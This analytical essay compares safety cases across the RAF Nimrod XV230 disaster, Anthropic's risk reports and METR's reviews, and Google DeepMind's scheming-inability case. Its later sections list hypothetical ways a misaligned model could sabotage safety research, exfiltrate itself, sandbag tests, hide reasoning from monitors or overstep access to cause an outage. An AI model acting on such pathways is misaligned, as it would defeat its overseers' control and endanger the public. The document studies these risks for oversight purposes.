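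On September 30, 2026, NNSA set off a large underground explosion in Nevada, using chemical explosives, to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). In October, the government had still not said clearly whether nuclear explosions would resume, according to the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi (*ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*).

Opponents of testing say it would help rivals more than the United States. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) say that if Washington resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. Arms control advocates also fear that resuming tests would wreck the international system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. When DiNanno testified, Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada, where the test site is, noted that the government already vouches for the stockpile every year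 without explosive tests.

Even if DiNanno is right that China has tested in secret, those tests are not evidence that an American warhead is defective. They may be a reason to worry about what China is learning, but the annual assessment does not cover that.

Some experts want explosive tests to make sure that aging weapons still work. How much a test would show depends on the kind of doubt. If the worry is that a few warheads are duds, a handful of successful explosions would prove even less than the missile's 300 successful flights did, because the failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent after ten successes. But a single explosion could reveal a flaw shared by every warhead of a type, which no amount of simulation with a wrong model would reveal.

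The case for a test is therefore strongest when scientists suspect a specific shared flaw that other experiments can't confirm or rule out. The law already requires the laboratory directors and Strategic Command's commander to identify much the same kind of problem each year. JASON's 2026 findings don't indicate such a flaw in today's plutonium. If one did appear, preparing a test could take 18 months or more, according to an estimate a defense official gave GAO in the mid-2000s. A successful test would show only that the warhead worked at its age on that day.

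## The Nimrod safety case and the independent adviser who approved it

The British government learned that the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) patrol aircraft, was wrong because one of the aircraft exploded the year after the safety case was finished. Nobody has yet had to find out whether an annual warhead assessment was wrong.

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire on a surveillance mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the air safety consultancy Aerossurance, says that eleven minutes after the aircraft refueled in flight, the crew reported warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, declared an emergency and turned toward Kandahar. Their last radio contact came five minutes after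 the first warning, and shortly afterward a Harrier pilot flying above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

An RAF board of inquiry concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched an exposed part of a hot-air duct. The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialized in aviation, to examine the wider causes, and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during the refueling, though a leaking coupling was also possible. The duct could reach about 400 degrees. It ran through a bay that the crew couldn't get to and that had no automatic fire suppression.

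### How three organizations accepted the case

British regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in 2001. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a British defense technology company, acted as independent adviser.

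BAE was supposed to identify the hazards and assess each one, but it left 40 percent of them "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", with some in both groups. Many had only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. BAE had therefore listed the danger that most likely destroyed XV230, but nobody had properly assessed it.

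At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that the work was complete. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards remained open or unclassified. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, he recalled that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

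The project team could have discovered the gaps by reading BAE's reports carefully, but it missed them and signed off BAE's work. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without adequate supervision and had not followed its own safety management plan.

QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. According to the review, QinetiQ asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

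The project team had to deal with the open hazards in the third phase. It classified H73 as "Tolerable", on a basis that the review calls "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". The ministry's own team made this final decision, although Haddon-Cave in his 2017 speech described the safety case as entirely outsourced. The team also had a recent warning from November 2004, when a section of the same duct system ruptured on another Nimrod before the safety case was finished.

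When the review came out, BAE Systems apologized and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). The defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologized on behalf of the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ said it would try to learn from the report, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*.

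### Thirty years of flying as proof

According to Haddon-Cave, most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He thought this assumption had undermined the whole process, since they treated the safety case as paperwork to support what they already believed.

A service record is legitimate evidence, and Ministry of Defence guidance on safety cases lists historical information alongside analysis, tests and judgment. But a record covers only the aircraft and the flights that produced it, and the Nimrod had changed a great deal. The original builders fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969. British Aerospace, BAE's predecessor, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for refueling in flight in about 1989. The review identifies all three as design flaws that played a crucial part in the loss.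 Flights before the refueling equipment was installed could not show whether fuel would overflow from it onto the duct.

The RAF also flew its Nimrods much harder from the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and kept extending the aging fleet's retirement date. Seals and couplings that had held in earlier years might fail as the aircraft aged.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fleet had refueled in the air 3,000 times without a fire. By the rule of three, the chance of a fire could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 per refueling. A fleet that refueled 200 times a year could then lose an aircraft every five years on average. Another 30,000 flights without refueling would add no evidence about this hazard, even if they made the safety case look stronger.

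The record also included fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s, which people came to regard as normal because no disaster followed. An engineer could have seen them as a warning that one of the two things needed for a fire was often present.

If people have already settled on a conclusion, they only have to find documents that support it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights the review's description of the safety case as an "archaeological" exercise, in which people dug up old design data and did little fresh analysis. People working this way treat an open hazard as unfinished paperwork, when they should treat it as a reason to doubt that the aircraft is safe. This probably helps explain how H73 came to be rated "Tolerable" without anyone establishing that it was.

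*DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems for certification, observes that the Nimrod safety case drew attention away from the basic requirement that fuel and ignition should meet only in the combustion chamber. A much simpler and more useful check would have been to look for every other place where they could meet, as an engineer trying to prove the aircraft unsafe would do first.

### Why independence did not help

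QinetiQ was not financially independent in the sense that the National Academies used for software reviewers, because its customer was the project team. It still looks fairly independent on paper, since it was a separate company from BAE and had not written the safety case. The US Navy's weapon safety board, by contrast, has members from the commands that develop the weapons.

The review found that QinetiQ never clarified its role and that the project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. It was therefore unclear what QinetiQ's signature meant. The project team could take it as confirmation that an outsider had checked BAE's analysis, when nobody at QinetiQ had. Money may also have made QinetiQ less willing to object, but the review's findings point to the confusion over its role as the more basic failure.

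An extra signature makes a missed hazard less likely only if the signatory checks the safety case. If BAE, the project team and QinetiQ each had a one-in-ten chance of missing a fatal hazard, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it once in a thousand times. But if the last two signed without reading, the chance would be one in ten. Multiplying the three chances in that case would be the same error as multiplying the failure rates of two switches that share a connector.

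The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, were best placed to notice a problem because they flew the aircraft and repaired its leaks. They were not involved in the safety case, and hardly anyone at the base knew that it existed.

The project team also had other priorities. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a target to cut the defense logistics organization's costs by 20 percent in about five years, along with repeated reorganizations. Group Captain George Baber, who led the project team, told the review that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers from the chain of airworthiness responsibility above him. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the personal failures in the team but did not excuse them.

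In 1998, before the cuts began, the RAF's flight safety inspectorate warned the ministry that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. Notes from a meeting that September describe the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The inspectorate later disappeared in the reorganizations.

### The duty holder and the new regulator

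Haddon-Cave wanted an independent authority to regulate military aviation, and the government created the Military Aviation Authority on April 1, 2010. The government accepted 62 of the review's 84 recommendations in full and 18 in principle (Military Aviation Authority, 2014). The authority is separate from the teams that buy and support aircraft, but it is part of the Ministry of Defence.

The review also called for duty holders in the front-line commands, meaning named commanders who are personally answerable for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. This puts the main responsibility on the operating side, with someone who can see how hard the crews are flying and what keeps breaking, whereas in the American system program managers and acquisition officials sign for the risk.

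This should make it harder for a project team to accept a risk on behalf of people who don't know about it, and it gives one person a strong reason to read the file. But a commander who needs aircraft for a war is also under pressure, and usually has to rely on engineers to explain the hazards. A duty holder who received the Nimrod file with H73 marked "Tolerable" might well have believed that rating.

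Haddon-Cave recommended bringing safety cases in-house, with a major role for front-line maintainers and operators. He wanted the regulator to own one short, continuously updated document for each type of aircraft. Involving maintainers and operators would have brought in the missing knowledge, but a regulator that owns the document is poorly placed to criticize it. *MASSC Issue 3*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on air system safety cases, makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing the risks, which leaves the regulator freer to object.

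The changes did not end the RAF's airworthiness problems. In November 2016 the RAF effectively grounded its six Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection found major faults in the wiring and cabin conditioning systems, before the faults had killed anyone. Aerossurance reported that a 2017 seminar on aging aircraft discussed poor wiring maintenance. Aerossurance also questioned how much had improved since 2006, though it credited new officials with positive action.

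### Do safety cases breed false confidence?

Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod. People who write a safety case are trying to show that a system is safe, so they are likely to notice evidence that helps them and explain away the rest. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for improving the method, calls this confirmation bias "a natural concern". Haddon-Cave similarly complained that people in general used military safety cases to argue that a platform was safe instead of examining why it might not be. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", but the government rejected this.

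The usual reply is that the Nimrod's safety case was badly made and badly reviewed. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), which proposes similar written arguments for data-driven technology, attributes part of the failure to the organizations that produced the safety case. Haddon-Cave told the nuclear engineers that safety cases were "invaluable" when used properly. He believed a competent one for the Nimrod would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

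The details of H73 partly support the defenders. BAE's work was poor, but it listed the hazard and marked it as unresolved. Without a safety case, the ministry might have had only the 30-year record and its confidence in that record. Anyone who read the reports could have asked why so many hazards were still open.

The reply is weak because safety cases are so often badly made. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began reporting in 2001, heard that railway safety cases were bureaucratic, that companies left the writing to consultants, and that auditors checked the paperwork but not what happened in practice. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* describes a butcher involved in a food-poisoning outbreak whose written hygiene plan made physically impossible claims about how fast his meat cooled, which inspectors missed. A regulator can't treat such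 mistakes as exceptions if capable organizations keep making them.

These examples suggest that a safety case is dangerous when its writers expect a particular answer and its reviewers don't look for a different one. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, warned that safety cases need people skilled at challenging assumptions as well as people who can build the argument, and that the challengers are too often missing. The examples don't show how many safety cases prevented accidents, because inquiries are held after accidents happen.

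*Assurance 2.0* would make the challenge part of the safety case. The people writing the case would have to search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. They could also write a countercase, arguing that the main claim is false. For the Nimrod, that would have meant making the best case that the aircraft could catch fire in flight, and H73 would have been an obvious place to start.

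Outside reviewers can also search for defeaters, as a team did for an AI developer in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). But *Assurance 2.0* notes that external reviewers usually arrive toward the end. By the time QinetiQ could review BAE's reports, the Nimrod's refueling equipment was about 15 years old, and a serious objection could have meant grounding or modifying aircraft that the RAF was using in two wars.

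## Anthropic's risk reports and the outside reviews of them

Anthropic's outside reviewers read its safety arguments closely, whereas QinetiQ signed off on the Nimrod's safety case without reading BAE's reports. But by the time the reviewers published their detailed objections, Anthropic's Claude models were already in use. Anthropic's rules also don't require it to act on an objection.

Anthropic makes these arguments in periodic risk reports, which assess its safeguards and the catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets the rules for the reports. The company adopted the policy voluntarily and has issued nine versions since September 2023.

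### Who signs a risk report

A report comes out every three to six months. It covers every model that Anthropic has released to the public, plus some internal models that could pose much greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic has to address at least four dangers:

- A model could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could help a well-funded team develop new ones.
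- A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could commit sabotage.
- AI could automate so much research, especially AI research, that all the other threats arrive very quickly.

Experts at Anthropic estimate the residual risk from each danger and draft the report. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then approve the report and any model development or release plans that depend on it.

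Anthropic assesses its own risks in these reports, and the same two people sign them whether a risk is rated very low or high. In a US weapons program, a more senior official makes the decision when the risk is rated higher.

After approving the report, the two executives send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only if "marginal risk" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, meaning the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. A developer could use that argument to excuse almost any release, so requiring more approvals for it makes sense.

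In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust two new powers, as Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy changes. The Trust can request an external review of all or part of a risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It isn't publicly clear whether the Trust has used either power.

At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the unredacted report, so many people inside the company could object if the public version were misleading. Staff can also report violations of the policy anonymously. About once a year, Anthropic hires outsiders to check whether it followed its main procedures, but they don't judge whether its risk assessments are right.

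### When an outside review is mandatory

Anthropic must get an external review, public or private, if the Trust requests one. Otherwise, a review is mandatory only if a report meets two conditions. First, it must cover a model that Anthropic considers "highly capable", such as one that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Second, the public version must leave out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report meets the second condition.

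Unless the Trust asks for one, Anthropic therefore doesn't need an external review of a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold, or of a complete public report on a model above it. The policy's summary table lists external review for models above the threshold without mentioning redactions, but according to a footnote, the table adds no commitments. Anthropic hasn't said publicly that any model has crossed the threshold, so the reviews so far appear to have been voluntary, unless the Trust requested any of them.

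The policy is stricter about who can do a mandatory review, and it defines the job much more clearly than the Nimrod project team defined QinetiQ's. Reviewers need expertise in how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead people. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and their income can't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

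Even a mandatory review comes late. Reviewers get the report after the executives have approved it, within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Because reports can be six months apart, outside comments on a model released just after one report might not appear for about seven months. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy doesn't require outsiders to review it.

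### The pilot report of 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties that the policy might impose later. They examined the risk that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, both already publicly released, would take misaligned actions on their own that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible.

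Two other Anthropic employees wrote an internal review. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote an external one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's report considered nine pathways by which a model might prepare the way for a catastrophe:

1. doing deliberately poor work across much of Anthropic's safety research
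2. sabotaging particular safety projects
3. hiding flaws in code that a later misaligned model could use
4. corrupting the training data of later models
5. leaking information that damages the company
6. copying itself out of the company and operating independently
7. running inside the company for a long time without permission
8. sabotaging research at other large AI developers
9. distorting decisions in major governments

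A saboteur would generally need the ability to commit sabotage, a way to avoid discovery and a motive. Anthropic made one general claim about each, and METR graded the claims on the rigor of the argument, the information provided and METR's own agreement with the claim.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigor | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall: Opus 4 contributes very little to catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
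| 1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| 2. Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| 3. Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

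"Sufficient" means that METR found minor problems at most. "Non-critical" means that it found at least one significant problem, but none that significantly affected the report's main conclusion. METR also agreed that each of the nine pathways added little risk. It wanted more information about corrupted training data and sabotage of particular safety projects, because Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of either.

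The first claim was the easiest to support, since a tester can give Opus 4 a long task and watch it fail. METR's main reservation was that a very expensive setup might make the model reliable on software tasks that take an hour, but METR didn't think this would make the model dangerous.

The claims that the model couldn't hide its goals and that it had nothing to hide were harder to test. Anthropic's evidence for them came partly from reading what the model writes as it works through a problem. METR thought the model might have simple bad motives that never appeared in that text, and that it might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believed. If so, Anthropic would have less reason to believe either claim, and both could fail for the same reason, like the two missile switches that shared a connector. METR still considered significant sabotage unlikely, given experience with earlier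 models and this model's limited abilities.

### What METR had to take on trust

METR saw much more than the public did. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples of data from earlier tests of the model's behavior, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomous abilities. The public version omits text that might help people misuse models or that would reveal commercial secrets (Anthropic, 2025). METR agreed with the redactions on balance and confirmed that the public version marked all of them.

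METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. These included:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities.
- METR knew about any unusual tool or feature that would substantially increase those abilities.
- The model's written reasoning was unedited, and Anthropic had not trained the model to make it look acceptable to people.
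- Nobody had seen the model deliberately perform badly on tests.
- METR had enough access to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.

Each is an assumption that would become a defeater if false. Asking about them was a good use of limited time, because a reviewer can find out which facts the argument depends on even without being able to rerun the company's training.

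In answer to one question, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. If training discourages a model from writing suspicious things, the absence of suspicious text shows less about what the model is doing. Anthropic revised parts of the report but did not allow METR to publish the checklist answers.

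METR tried to verify the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it managed to interview only one, whose account wasn't substantially different. To judge how much more capable Opus 4 could be than an earlier model, METR used Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power, which it couldn't check. On whistleblowing, it had Anthropic's statement that nobody had reported a violation related to sabotage risks. A review that relies on a company's own statements in this way is much better at catching honest mistakes than lies.

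Anthropic completed the main draft on August 20, 2025, and published the report and both reviews on October 28. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the final 12 were new, so the two organizations resolved more than 11 of the original 23.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication. METR said that Anthropic made no modifications and that the check didn't change METR's conclusions or tone. The exchange clearly improved the report, but it took ten weeks, and people were using both models throughout.

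### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it decided that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. But it acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it wanted. It therefore published a sabotage risk report for the model on February 10, in which it again called the risk very low but not negligible.

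This report dropped the pathway about leaks and made four general claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* accepted the overall conclusion but raised more doubts about the argument than METR had in 2025. METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment of its behavior.

METR did agree with a separate claim, that this assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals. But that result is reassuring only if the assessment would probably have caught such goals had the model had them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 5 percent chance before the assessment that the model had dangerous goals, and that a model without them always passes. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.5 percent if the assessment catches such goals 90 percent of the time, but only to about 3.6 percent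 if it catches them 30 percent of the time.

METR suspected the assessment was less sensitive than Anthropic thought, partly because models can detect when a test scenario is artificial. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehavior that turned up elsewhere, so METR thought it might have missed more. METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of limits on what the model could do on its own. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic employees.

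Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and the answers reduced some of METR's concerns and increased another. An automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks. Employees had done a basic manual check of whether the unscanned tasks looked more worrying than the others, which substantially reduced METR's concern. Anthropic also disclosed errors in an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The errors had probably made the model look more capable than it was, so METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

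None of this was in the redacted passages. METR saw all five and found that they had little influence on its conclusions. Anthropic's rule on mandatory reviews depends partly on how much the public version leaves out, but METR learned some of the most useful facts by asking about things that weren't in the report at all. An outside reviewer could therefore be useful even when a company publishes a report in full.

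Anthropic revised the report, and METR also reviewed the new version. METR had previously mostly accepted the claim that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and it fully accepted the claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It remained uncertain whether the model could hide such goals.

METR announced both reviews on March 12, about five weeks after Opus 4.6 was released. In its summary, METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. This evidence is legitimate, but nobody could have had it when Anthropic decided to release the model. It is also weak evidence against slow or hidden sabotage, which might not cause a visible incident for months.

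#### A weak argument for a conclusion that METR accepted

The company also published its first full risk report under the new policy in February. METR reviewed the section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. On May 8, about three months after Opus 4.6's release, METR announced that the section did not adequately support this conclusion.

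Much of the evidence again came from a survey asking employees how useful the model was. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Its own earlier research had also shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could add to the danger by greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

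A single credible example would be enough to show that the model can do a researcher's job, so a majority of employees saying it can't doesn't settle the question. If 19 employees say it can't and the twentieth doesn't answer, the twentieth may be the one who has seen it do the work.

METR said it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of Anthropic's planned changes, reached the same verdict.

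Safety cases normally put the burden of proof on the developer. By that standard, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without an adequate argument on automated research. The later evidence suggests that the release did no serious harm, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough reasons at the time.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covers February to July and raises the risk rating for misalignment from very low to low. It bases that rating on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that safeguards would probably stop most of the harmful behavior the report considers. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility METR had emphasized in March.

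The report also covers an unreleased model, "Model 2", and describes a review done before Anthropic starts using a model internally. Another section contains Claude's own review of the misalignment argument. Such a review may well reveal a gap in the reasoning, but it can hardly count as independent when the question is whether Anthropic's models are trustworthy.

The report's most troubling disclosure was that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months, across 133 million exchanges between contractors and Anthropic's models, according to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic retroactively worsened its February rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It kept its rating for automated research at low, but with less confidence because its models were doing too well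 on its best tests for the scores to show much, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The gap shows a limit of reviewing documents. An expert could agree with every step of a careful argument that the filters work and never learn that the filters were off for one group of users. To find out, a reviewer needs access to the systems or records of which safeguards were running for which users.

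SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It has already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, although Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. METR, which has had six people working with employee-level access since October 2026, doesn't need approval to publish.

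SecureBio's terms seem to fall short of the policy's standard for a full external review, which lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential. Under those terms, if the review never appears, the public won't know whether SecureBio failed to finish it or Anthropic didn't like it.

### What a negative review could change

A weapons program can override the Navy's board only if an authorized official accepts the specific risk. Anthropic's policy has no such step. If an outside reviewer concludes that a risk is too high, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer don't have to sign again, delay anything or reply in public.

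METR's questions led to a correction about training in 2025 and to revisions of both reports it reviewed in 2026. There is no public evidence that a review has delayed or restricted a model. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions each time, so how Anthropic would respond to a disagreement is untested.

A strongly negative review could still have an effect. Employees, customers and lawmakers would read it, and some employees might object or leave. The Trust could ask for another review, and it chooses some of the directors who oversee the chief executive. Anthropic says it wants reviewers' judgments to carry significant weight with the public and its employees. All of these effects depend on publication, so reviewers' right to publish matters more under this policy than it does for a Navy board, whose objection has a formal effect even if it stays secret.

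#### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. On February 24, Anthropic announced a rewrite that dropped this commitment (Anthropic, 2026). It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

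Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's own protections are worse. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

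The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so outsiders mainly have to trust the company. In an earlier post, Zvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, though he gave it credit for admitting the change in advance. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, welcomes the risk reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as a gain in transparency but points out that they still largely rely on self-reporting. GovAI would rather have a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

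The August report gives Anthropic's defenders some support. Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap when it would have been easier to say nothing, and Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured, assuming the company hadn't left out something worse. But readers of a self-reported document can't check that assumption.

Competition doesn't justify reviewing models only after their release, though it is a reasonable argument against an open-ended pause. The policy gives outside reviewers 30 days, so waiting for them would delay each model by about a month, or less if they started while Anthropic was still testing. A month is a long time in this industry, but it is far from the unilateral halt Anthropic warns about. Anthropic's better reason is that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for outside reviews, and it calls its own use of them an experiment. It says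 it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust examine a report, and may require this later.

Anthropic recommends much stricter oversight for the industry than it practices itself. It writes that the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. Under its current policy, its chief executive, Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether Anthropic's own arguments are adequate. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing.

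## Google DeepMind's safety case and an uninvited review

METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments with the company's help. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, published a safety case in May 2025. A team of six outsiders later reviewed it on their own initiative and had little contact with the company.

The safety case was part of a research paper by Mary Phuong and eight colleagues, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals. This avoided having to show that the model had no unintended goals, which would have been very hard.

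### Two abilities a schemer would need

Phuong and colleagues considered three ways a model working inside the company could do damage: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, or steering people toward bad decisions. They argued that to cause severe harm in any of these ways, a model would need both situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use facts about the setting the model is running in, and a basic level would be enough. Stealth is the ability to act against its overseers' wishes without their noticing, and the model would have to be as good at this as the most skilled humans.

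Phuong and colleagues base the high bar for stealth on a comparison with employees. They argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies. If a company oversees a model about as closely, the model would have to hide its actions as well as those few people could.

A schemer would need both abilities, so the argument succeeds if the model lacks either one. But a model could have sandbagged, or deliberately done badly, on both sets of tests. Both results could then be wrong at once, much as the missile's two switches could fail together. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that sandbagging might have affected their results and didn't rule it out.

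### The sixteen tests

Eleven of the tests measured situational awareness. In most of them, the model worked as an agent on a computer and could finish its task only if it noticed that its settings were limiting it. The other five measured stealth by giving the model an objective to pursue without raising suspicion. In one, it handled customer-support tickets under a set of rules while a separate system made occasional checks.

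Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most demanding stealth tests and generally failed the situational awareness tests. The clearest exception was a test of steering human decisions, in which models succeeded undetected 35 to 56 percent of the time. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the next model, released that November, solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges. The company described these results as broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models.

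Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that they had few human scores to compare with the model's, and said readers should take the human scores "with a pinch of salt". They also called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

### Four person-months of review

Six reviewers from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. Each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had no access to the model or internal documents.

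The reviewers used the method described in *Assurance 2.0*, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had co-written. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and listed doubts, so that nobody would simply adopt a colleague's opinion.

They then drew a model of the system that the safety case was supposed to cover. It had eleven parts, including the people who assign and approve work, the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the tools, the monitors and the logs. Google DeepMind's tests examined only one of these parts, the language model.

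The team also traced risk pathways, or ways a model inside Google could cause severe harm. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access to an important system. The agent changes some settings, the change passes automated checks, and a human reviewer approves it without seeing the danger. The new settings later cause an outage that hits payment processors, airlines and hospitals. A model could cause this without bad intentions, stealth or situational awareness.

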